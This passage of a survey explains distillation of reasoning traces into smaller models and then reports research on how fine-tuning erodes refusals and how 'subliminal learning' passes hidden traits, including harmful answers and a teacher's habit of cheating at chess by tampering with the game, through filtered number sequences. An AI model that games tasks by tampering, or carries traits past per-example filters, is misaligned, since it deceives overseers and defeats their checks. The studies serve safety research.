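| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| *GPT-4o, for comparison* | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

DeepSeek does not give scores for the starting models, but two other teams tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the 32B base. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) report 26.7% on AIME 2024, 84.0% on MATH-500 and 49.0% on GPQA Diamond. *LIMO* gives 16.5% on AIME 2024. By these figures, DeepSeek's traces brought the 32B student 46 to 56 points above Alibaba's version on AIME. The true gain may be smaller, since a later table by Muennighoff and colleagues puts the student at 58.3% instead of 72.6%, but it would still be more than 30 points.

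### Traces or reinforcement learning

R1 had learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek tested whether a smaller model could do the same without a teacher. It trained the Qwen2.5 32B base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

| Training of Qwen2.5 32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
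| DeepSeek's traces only | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

If this run used the full batch of 512 answers at every step, the model generated more than five million answers and still ended up well behind. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that the model finds by itself. A teacher's trace shows the student how to solve problems it would almost never have solved alone. In DeepSeek's early experiments with a 7B and a 16B model, reinforcement learning produced no meaningful improvement on AIME.

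The comparison leaves out the cost of the teacher. DeepSeek estimates that R1's post-training took 147,000 GPU hours, or about $294,000, on top of the cost of a very large base model. Distillation was cheaper for the student only because someone had already paid to train the teacher. The Qwen3 8B results showed that the two methods also work well together.

### One problem as a bare answer and as a trace

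One of DeepSeek's training examples concerns positive numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ that add up to 17. $S_n$ is the smallest possible value of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sqrt{(2k-1)^2+a_k^2}$$

and the task is to find the only $n$ for which $S_n$ is a whole number. The table sets a bare answer beside an outline of the trace.

| Stage | Bare answer | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | | Pictures each square root as the long side of a right triangle, then turns to calculus |
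| Minimum | | Finds that $a_k=17(2k-1)/n^2$, which gives $S_n=\sqrt{n^4+289}$ |
| First check | | Remarks that this "seems too simplified" and goes back over the steps |
| Whole-number condition | | Calls the whole number $m$ and writes $(m-n^2)(m+n^2)=289$, so the factors are 1 and 289, or 17 and 17 |
| Elimination | | Rejects 17 and 17, which would make $n$ zero |
| Result | 12 | $n^2=144$, so $n=12$ |
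| Second check | | Confirms that $\sqrt{12^4+17^2}=145$ |

A model trained on the bare answer mostly learns to link one question to one number. If the total were 3 instead of 17, knowing the answer 12 would not help, but the steps in the trace would lead to $n=2$. The final "12" in the trace is easy to predict because "$n^2=144$" comes just before it, so most of the training signal comes from the earlier steps. Those steps use techniques, such as factoring a difference of squares, that recur in many other problems.

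The trace solves the problem inefficiently. Laid end to end, the triangles form a path between opposite corners of a rectangle 17 wide and $n^2$ high, and the shortest path is the diagonal, $\sqrt{17^2+n^4}$. The trace mentions a straight line but reaches the same formula through a page of calculus instead. A person writing up the solution would probably cut the detour and the checks. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) argues that human-written responses are often worse training data because they leave out reflection and verification.

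A program can also compare "12" with a known answer and discard the trace if they don't match. Alpaca had no such check to keep the mean of 6.4 out of its student's training data. The check is useful but apparently not essential. An LLM judge rated only 53.6% of the traces in Muennighoff and colleagues' dataset as correct, yet the student trained on them still improved a great deal. They deliberately kept the wrong traces to capture the process of reasoning, not just correct solutions.

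Finally, DeepSeek's data cover a narrow range. Three quarters of the examples are mathematics or code, so the student model trains on the same techniques thousands of times, as in the local imitation that worked in 2023. Alpaca's 52,002 records, each a few dozen words long, covered recipes, poems, grammar and much else.

### A thousand traces

DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, which leaves open how many a student needs. Muennighoff and colleagues, including Alpaca's adviser Tatsunori Hashimoto, tried 1,000. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Google Gemini model write a trace and an answer for each. They removed faulty records and every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. To choose the 1,000 from the rest, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question from it, favouring questions with long traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct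 on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

They also trained the same model on other selections from the pool:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| 1,000 selected (s1) | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

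A random sample of a thousand examples produced 6.6 of the 9 points gained on MATH-500. Selection seems to have mattered more on AIME, but the selected set's lead over the random sample is only four problems out of 30. The comparison with the full pool is even less certain. The 95% interval for the difference on AIME runs from 13 points in favour of s1 to 20 points in favour of the full pool, so the test could easily have missed a real benefit from more data.

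The thousand traces also contain more text than all of Alpaca's responses, at 4.7 million tokens compared with about three million. When Muennighoff and colleagues cut each example off at 4,096 tokens, 74% of the examples lost their endings, and the AIME score fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. The student's reasoning also became three times as long, presumably because the student was trained on few examples of how to stop and answer. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) proposes removing the middle of each trace instead of the end.

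*LIMO* trained the same starting model on 817 examples and reports 57.1% on AIME 2024. Its team started with tens of millions of problems and kept those that even strong reasoning models often failed to solve. The solutions came from people and from several models, including R1, and the team chose among them by how well they were organized, explained and checked.

Two of *LIMO*'s experiments examine what made the examples useful. In one, the team sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels of quality. Training on the best level instead of the worst added about 15 points on AIME. Students trained on better solutions also wrote longer answers with more words like "wait", so the quality measure may partly reflect length. In the other, R1 wrote all the solutions and the team varied only the problems. A student trained on 500 problems from past AIME contests reached 51.5%, 16 points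 higher than one trained on easier problems. That score is close to *LIMO*'s full result, even though the team didn't select among solutions.

The teacher had a large effect too. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues had R1 write new traces for the same 1,000 questions and trained a second model, s1.1. They later compared it with other 32B students, using the 2025 contest as well:

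| Student | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, with Gemini's traces | 1,000 | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| s1.1, with R1's traces | 1,000 | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | 56.3% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 804,745 | 58.3% | 49.6% |

In this table, s1.1 did as well with 1,000 traces as DeepSeek's model did with 800,000 examples. But s1.1 started from a model that Alibaba had already instruction-tuned, while DeepSeek started from the base model and needed some of its examples to teach skills that s1.1's starting model already had. Each contest also has only 30 problems, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way.

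### Towards a million traces

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite approach in *OpenThoughts*, repeatedly enlarging an open dataset of reasoning traces. Their student models' scores were still rising as the dataset approached a million examples. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists releases from the project with 114,000, one million and 1.2 million examples.

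*LIMO* reports that its 817 examples beat OpenThoughts's 114,000 traces on the same starting model, by 57.1% to 50.2% on AIME 2024 and by 72.8% to 58.3% on average over ten tests. This comparison is hard to accept as it stands, because the model trained on OpenThoughts barely improved on MATH-500, from 79.4% to 80.6%, and scored lower than its starting model on four other tests, though on one of them by only 0.1 points. Muennighoff and colleagues report that another 32B student, trained on only 17,000 traces from R1, scored 93.0% on MATH-500. Training on 114,000 good traces should improve a model, so something probably went wrong in the OpenThoughts run, such as unsuitable training settings.

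Training on more data gives better results in cleaner comparisons. *Z1* (2025) reports an average score of 53.1 after training on 107,000 traces about code, and 50.1 after training on a random 64,000 of them. In *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the mathematics in Mixture-of-Thoughts, a large open collection of traces. They averaged scores over seven sets of competition problems, with 16 attempts at each problem, which makes the results less noisy than those from a single contest.

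| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All traces | 31.8% |
| Random 20% | 23.9% |
| Longest 20% | 29.1% |
| 20% with the highest entropy score | 31.3% |
| 20% with the lowest entropy score | 11.8% |
| 80% with the highest entropy score | 34.6% |

The random fifth did eight points worse than the full set, so the data were not redundant. Selection made up nearly all of the loss. The score is based on entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If the model gives token $j$ a probability of $P_t(j)$ at position $t$, the entropy there is

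$$H_t=-\sum_j P_t(j)\log P_t(j)$$

A program scores each trace by summing the entropy of the 0.5% of positions where it is highest, which tend to be points where the reasoning could go several ways. Length strongly affects the score because the program adds the values instead of averaging them. A trace of 10,000 tokens has 50 terms in its sum, and one of 2,000 tokens has ten. Choosing the longest traces did almost as well, finishing two points behind, so the entropy sum seems to reflect something besides length.

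Selection succeeded more clearly here than it usually does with ordinary instruction data. But the best result came from keeping 80% of the data, so most of it was still useful.

### How much the base model contributes

The successful small datasets were all used to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whose pre-training included a great deal of mathematics. *LIMO* tested how much this pre-training matters by training the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. The two models have the same number of parameters and differ mainly in their pre-training.

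| Starting model, trained on LIMO's examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | 10.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 57.1% | 94.8% |

Even after training, the older model scored lower than the newer one had before training (16.5%). Model size also matters. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that a small Qwen2.5 model trained on examples from either LIMO or OpenThoughts solved only about 2% to 11% of the AIME 2024 problems, across several ways of altering the prompts.

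Larger datasets appear to reduce this dependence. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model a quarter of the size of Qwen1.5 32B, reached 50.4% after training on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. Llama 3's pre-training had already included a lot of mathematical text, which *LIMO* puts at 3.7 trillion tokens. Still, a few hundred traces seem to be enough only for a model that can nearly do the task already, while hundreds of thousands can help a much wider range of models.

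### Whether students learn more than to write "wait"

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the ability to reason is already present after pre-training and that their 1,000 traces merely activate it. This is close to LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis, and some evidence supports it. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek's 32B student solve problems, then checked whether a 1.5B Qwen model would have chosen the same token at each step. Most disagreements came at the start of a sentence, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". The rate of disagreement fell from about 40% to 15% within a sentence.

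These words change the reasoning that follows, even though they look like style. When s1 was about to finish, Muennighoff and colleagues could make it continue by adding "Wait" to its reasoning. In one example, s1 had counted two r's in "raspberry", and after the added "Wait" it recounted and found three. Adding "Wait" twice raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 53.3%, while adding "Hmm" or "Alternatively" made no difference. That gain is one more problem solved, which is weak evidence, and s1.1 gained nothing on AIME from the same method.

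Li, Yang and colleagues also found a difference from ordinary instruction tuning. An instruction-tuned model and its base model agree more and more as a response goes on, because the text so far indicates what kind of response it is. With the reasoning student, disagreement fell to about 20% of tokens and then rose to around 30%. They conclude that reasoning is not as superficial as following instructions. The test may understate the gap, since the small model was always given the larger one's solution up to that point.

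Repeated sampling is another way to test whether the traces taught a new ability. If training on them only made the right answer more likely to come first, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct might find that answer without the training by answering many times and taking the most common answer. Muennighoff and colleagues tried this with up to 64 answers per problem, and Qwen did not catch up with s1. This doesn't prove that the traces taught a new ability, because Qwen may sometimes have produced the right answer without it being the most common.

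### Transfer outside mathematics and code

Some of the gain carries over to another language and to neighbouring subjects. LIMO's training problems contained no Chinese, yet its score on a Chinese high-school competition rose from 27.3% to 75.4%. Its score on GPQA's science questions rose from 48.0% to 66.7%.

The transferred skill seems to disappear when the task changes more. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a project that builds training data for agents, tested several small models on nine benchmarks, including repairing software and working at a computer's command line. OpenThinker3-7B, trained on OpenThoughts' traces, averaged 0.6%, and DeepSeek's 7B student averaged 0.5%. Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model built for such work, averaged 26.0%. An agent has to issue commands in a fixed format and react to the results. Neither student had practised this, so unfamiliarity with the format may explain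 part of their low scores. Skill learned from agents' work can be narrow too. SWE-agent-LM-7B, which specializes in software repair, scored about 15% on two tests of that skill and close to zero on most of the others.

### High scores before reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune a model on reasoning traces and then train it with reinforcement learning, and they tend to choose the data that give the best score after fine-tuning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues trained hundreds of models through both stages to see whether this works (*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, 2025). In one set of runs with Llama 3 8B, the scores after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the final scores.

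Two common choices gave misleadingly good early scores. Training on the same traces for eight epochs gave better scores than two epochs before reinforcement learning, but worse ones after it. Choosing the shortest traces also raised scores quickly but left less room for improvement. With a Qwen3 model, more epochs of fine-tuning substantially raised the score before reinforcement learning but lowered the final result.

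A better predictor was pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose one student model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while a second has a 40% chance on every problem. The first scores higher on a single attempt, 50% to 40%, but with 16 attempts at each problem, the second solves almost all of them and the first still solves only half. The reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used compares several answers to the same problem, and the model learns nothing if all are right or all are wrong. The first student would therefore learn nothing from these problems, while the second could improve on nearly every one.

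Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues also found that rising loss on traces held out of training was a warning sign. Their results are a reason to be cautious about small datasets, which usually have to be repeated many times during training. For example, Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 for five epochs, and its score doesn't show how good a starting point it would be for reinforcement learning.

### What is left of the 2023 pessimism

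Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation does little to close the gap in ability between a weak model and a strong one, but this no longer holds for mathematics and code. In 2023, training on ShareGPT conversations closed about a fifth of LLaMA 13B's gap to ChatGPT on school math problems. On AIME 2024, where R1 scores 79.8%, DeepSeek's 32B student closed 60% to 86% of the gap between Alibaba's version and R1, depending on which of its two reported scores is right. This required only the teacher's text, not its probabilities.

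Their emphasis on the base model has held up much better. Training on the same 817 examples produced an excellent student from one 32B model and a poor one from another. Their finding that local imitation works better than broad imitation is also consistent with the newer results, since the new datasets concentrate on a few kinds of problem and the students fail at tasks far from them.

The traces have helped least on questions that require knowledge. DeepSeek's 1.5B student scores nine points higher than GPT-4o on MATH-500, where a few techniques solve many of the problems, but 16 points lower on GPQA Diamond, which also requires considerable knowledge of science. A trace can show the student how to use a fact, but the student still has to have learned that fact somewhere.

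## Safety behaviour and hidden traits that pass to the student

Training on a teacher's text can also change a student in ways that its developers didn't intend and may not test for. It can make the student less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and it can pass on a preference that appears nowhere in the text.

### Refusals have to be in the data

A base model has not been trained to refuse requests, so a student mostly learns to refuse from examples of refusals. Students trained on ShareGPT conversations copied some of ChatGPT's refusals along with its style, but general instruction datasets such as Alpaca's contain few refusals.

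*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested how many safety examples a student model needs. The team trained LLaMA 7B on 20,000 records from the cleaned Alpaca dataset, then repeated the training with 100 to 2,000 added examples in which GPT-3.5 Turbo responded safely to a dangerous request, usually by refusing. Adding a few hundred of these, about 3% of the data, made the student much safer without noticeably lowering its benchmark scores. With too many, the student began to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds. By comparison, LIMA's 1,000 training examples included 13 that dealt with harmful requests.

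### Harmless data that weaken refusals

LLaMA 7B had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so fine-tuning could not remove that behaviour. Many later students, including s1, start from a model that its developer has already instruction-tuned, often with safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two safety-trained models for one epoch on ordinary instruction data. Before and after this training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the responses from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5, the worst score.

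| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Training on Alpaca raised the number of worst-rated responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo from about 18 to 105. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that training that rewards only helpfulness may work against harmlessness. They also mixed 250 to 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data, but about 20% to 22% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses still received the worst rating.

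Later experiments produced even larger losses with far less data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Alpaca examples, both with full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, and with LoRA, which trains added parameters and was used to make Alpaca-LoRA.

| Training | Harmful responses | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
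| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Full fine-tuning damaged the model's MMLU performance as well as its refusals. After 5,000 examples, it scored barely better than guessing. Guo and colleagues used a higher learning rate than Qi and colleagues had used for Llama 2, and trained for five epochs instead of one, which probably explains part of the difference. They cite a 2025 paper in which Minseon Kim and colleagues attribute much of the problem to aggressive training settings. But refusals still seem unusually fragile. After 100 examples, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct had lost less than five points on MMLU, while its share of harmful responses had risen from 7.3% to 63.6%.

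The refusals were also easy to restore. In models trained on 100 Alpaca examples, further training on ten safety examples reduced harmful responses to zero. For models trained on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model can still recognize a dangerous request but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. Copying the final layer's activations (the numbers the layer computes) from a safe model into the damaged one restored 97% of the lost preference for refusing. Safety examples may therefore work better after the other training than mixed into it, although the two studies used different models and settings.

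*RefusalGuard* (2026) presents a training method that tries to prevent the loss in the first place. It reports that models fine-tuned on GSM8K's math problems kept their refusals much better with this method than with ordinary LoRA. However, the method may make models somewhat less capable. In another test, which included harmful training data, a Qwen model scored 63.5% on GSM8K with the method and 72.5% with LoRA.

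### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarizes the version that *Nature* published in April 2026. The teacher was GPT-4.1, prompted to have a favourite animal or tree, such as the owl. It wrote only numbers, and the student, also GPT-4.1, trained on them. When asked for its favourite, the student named the teacher's more than 60% of the time.

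*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup in more detail. A typical request lists a few numbers, such as 192, 437 and 362, and asks for up to ten more. A program discards every response that contains anything except numbers in the right format. The student trains on the remaining requests and responses, without the prompt about the favourite animal.

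In one control by Cloud and colleagues, a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite gave the same answers only 12% of the time, so training on numbers was not enough by itself. In another, they shuffled the numbers among the responses, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that shuffling sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. The effect also did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has a different base model.

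A teacher that gave harmful answers also passed this behaviour on to its student, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that skills can also spread this way. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to count letters in a string of words, had it answer unrelated Alpaca instructions, and removed any example that mentioned counting letters or spelling. After training on 11,000 of the answers, a student's letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. When the team trained only the attention layers of teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%.

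In another experiment, the teacher often tried to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for why teacher and student need to start from the same parameters. In outline, suppose both start at $\theta_0$, and training on the trait then moves the teacher by a small amount $d$. On any given input, the teacher's outputs change by roughly $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output depends on each parameter. The student now takes one step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With learning rate $\eta$, that step is

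$$s=\eta\,J^{\top}Jd$$

and its overlap with the teacher's own change is

$$d\cdot s=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input. Lists of numbers are enough to pass on a trait, provided the trait affects how the teacher writes numbers. If the student starts from different parameters than the teacher, it has a different matrix, so the overlap is no longer a square and the step could move the student toward the teacher or away from it.

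The argument covers only one small step, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using small networks that recognize handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The student trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognized 55% of real digits, where guessing would give 10%. Its updates overlapped very slightly with the direction that improves digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that overlap from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. In a similar test in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), accuracy was 75% when the networks started with the same parameters and under 10% when they did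 not.

Unlike the teacher in the argument, the owl teacher had only its prompt changed, not its parameters. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that such a prompt acts much like adding one fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. Training on the teacher's output gave the student a similar vector, and undoing that change removed more than half of the effect. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between them.

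### When teacher and student share a base model

Text-davinci-003 and LLaMA 7B did not meet this condition because OpenAI and Meta had pre-trained them separately, from different initial parameters. Alpaca was therefore unlikely to acquire a hidden preference through meaningless text such as lists of numbers. The same applies to the Qwen and Llama students that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces.

However, this condition is common today. It holds when a company uses one version of a model to write training data for the next, or when a developer fine-tunes an open model on text from another version of it. Kitkana and Arora note that developers often build a student from the teacher's parameters because this improves distillation. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that he considers accidents more likely than misuse at the largest companies (*'The best solution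 is to murder him in his sleep'*).

Using a different base model for the student does not fully prevent hidden traits from passing to it. Tang and colleagues used small models, mostly with 160 million parameters, and counted a student as affected only if it favoured the target animal more than every control student did. Among affected students, the median increase in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, but 0.8 points when they differed in initial parameters and the order of their pre-training data. On-policy distillation passed on the preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The teacher's probabilities can reveal a preference for an animal that neither model mentions in the text.

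Ordinary prose can also carry a trait between unrelated models. Feng and colleagues describe work by Andrew Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher with a particular preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered Alpaca's instructions. An LLM judge given the preference removed every answer in which it detected even a subtle sign of it. Students still acquired the preference, including some from other model families. Later analysis found faint traces of meaning in the remaining answers, so the mechanism is probably different from the one that transmits traits through numbers. It doesn't require a shared base model, and text-davinci-003 could in principle have influenced Alpaca this way.

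### What a filter misses when it reads one example at a time

AlpaGasus's accuracy ratings, like keyword filters and toxicity detectors, assess each example separately. But some properties are visible only across the whole dataset. Suppose a neutral teacher writes the number 437 in 1% of its sequences and a biased teacher writes it in 1.5%. One sequence containing 437 isn't enough to tell which teacher wrote it. In 10,000 sequences, though, the number would appear in about 150 from the biased teacher and 100 from the neutral one, a difference of five standard deviations.

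Such frequencies can carry much of the hidden signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, so that no sequence had any pattern of its own. 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. The signal in the GPT-4.1 nano experiment seems to have depended more on the order of the numbers.

Data selection alone can introduce a trait. Feng and colleagues describe a method by Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues that passes on a preference through a biased selection of ordinary examples from an existing dataset.

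The loss of refusals is a similar problem because it can come from harmless data, which gives a content filter nothing to remove. Guo and colleagues chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose training updates conflicted least with safety. Llama 3.1 trained on these examples gave harmful responses 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for a random 100, but it was still far less safe than before training.

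A dataset's safety also depends on how a developer trains on it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found no subliminal learning with full fine-tuning and concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that LoRA was responsible. Feng and colleagues showed that the amount of data matters too. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest LoRA adapter did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. LoRA protected refusals in Guo and colleagues' tests, but in these experiments it made hidden preferences easier to pass on.

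Some checks examine a dataset as a whole, such as one mentioned in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) that averages a model's internal representations over all the examples. Paraphrasing the data can also help, since it destroyed the signal in some earlier experiments, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). But a developer who doesn't know which trait to look for also needs to test the trained student, including its refusals, and compare it with a control student trained on a neutral model's answers to the same prompts.
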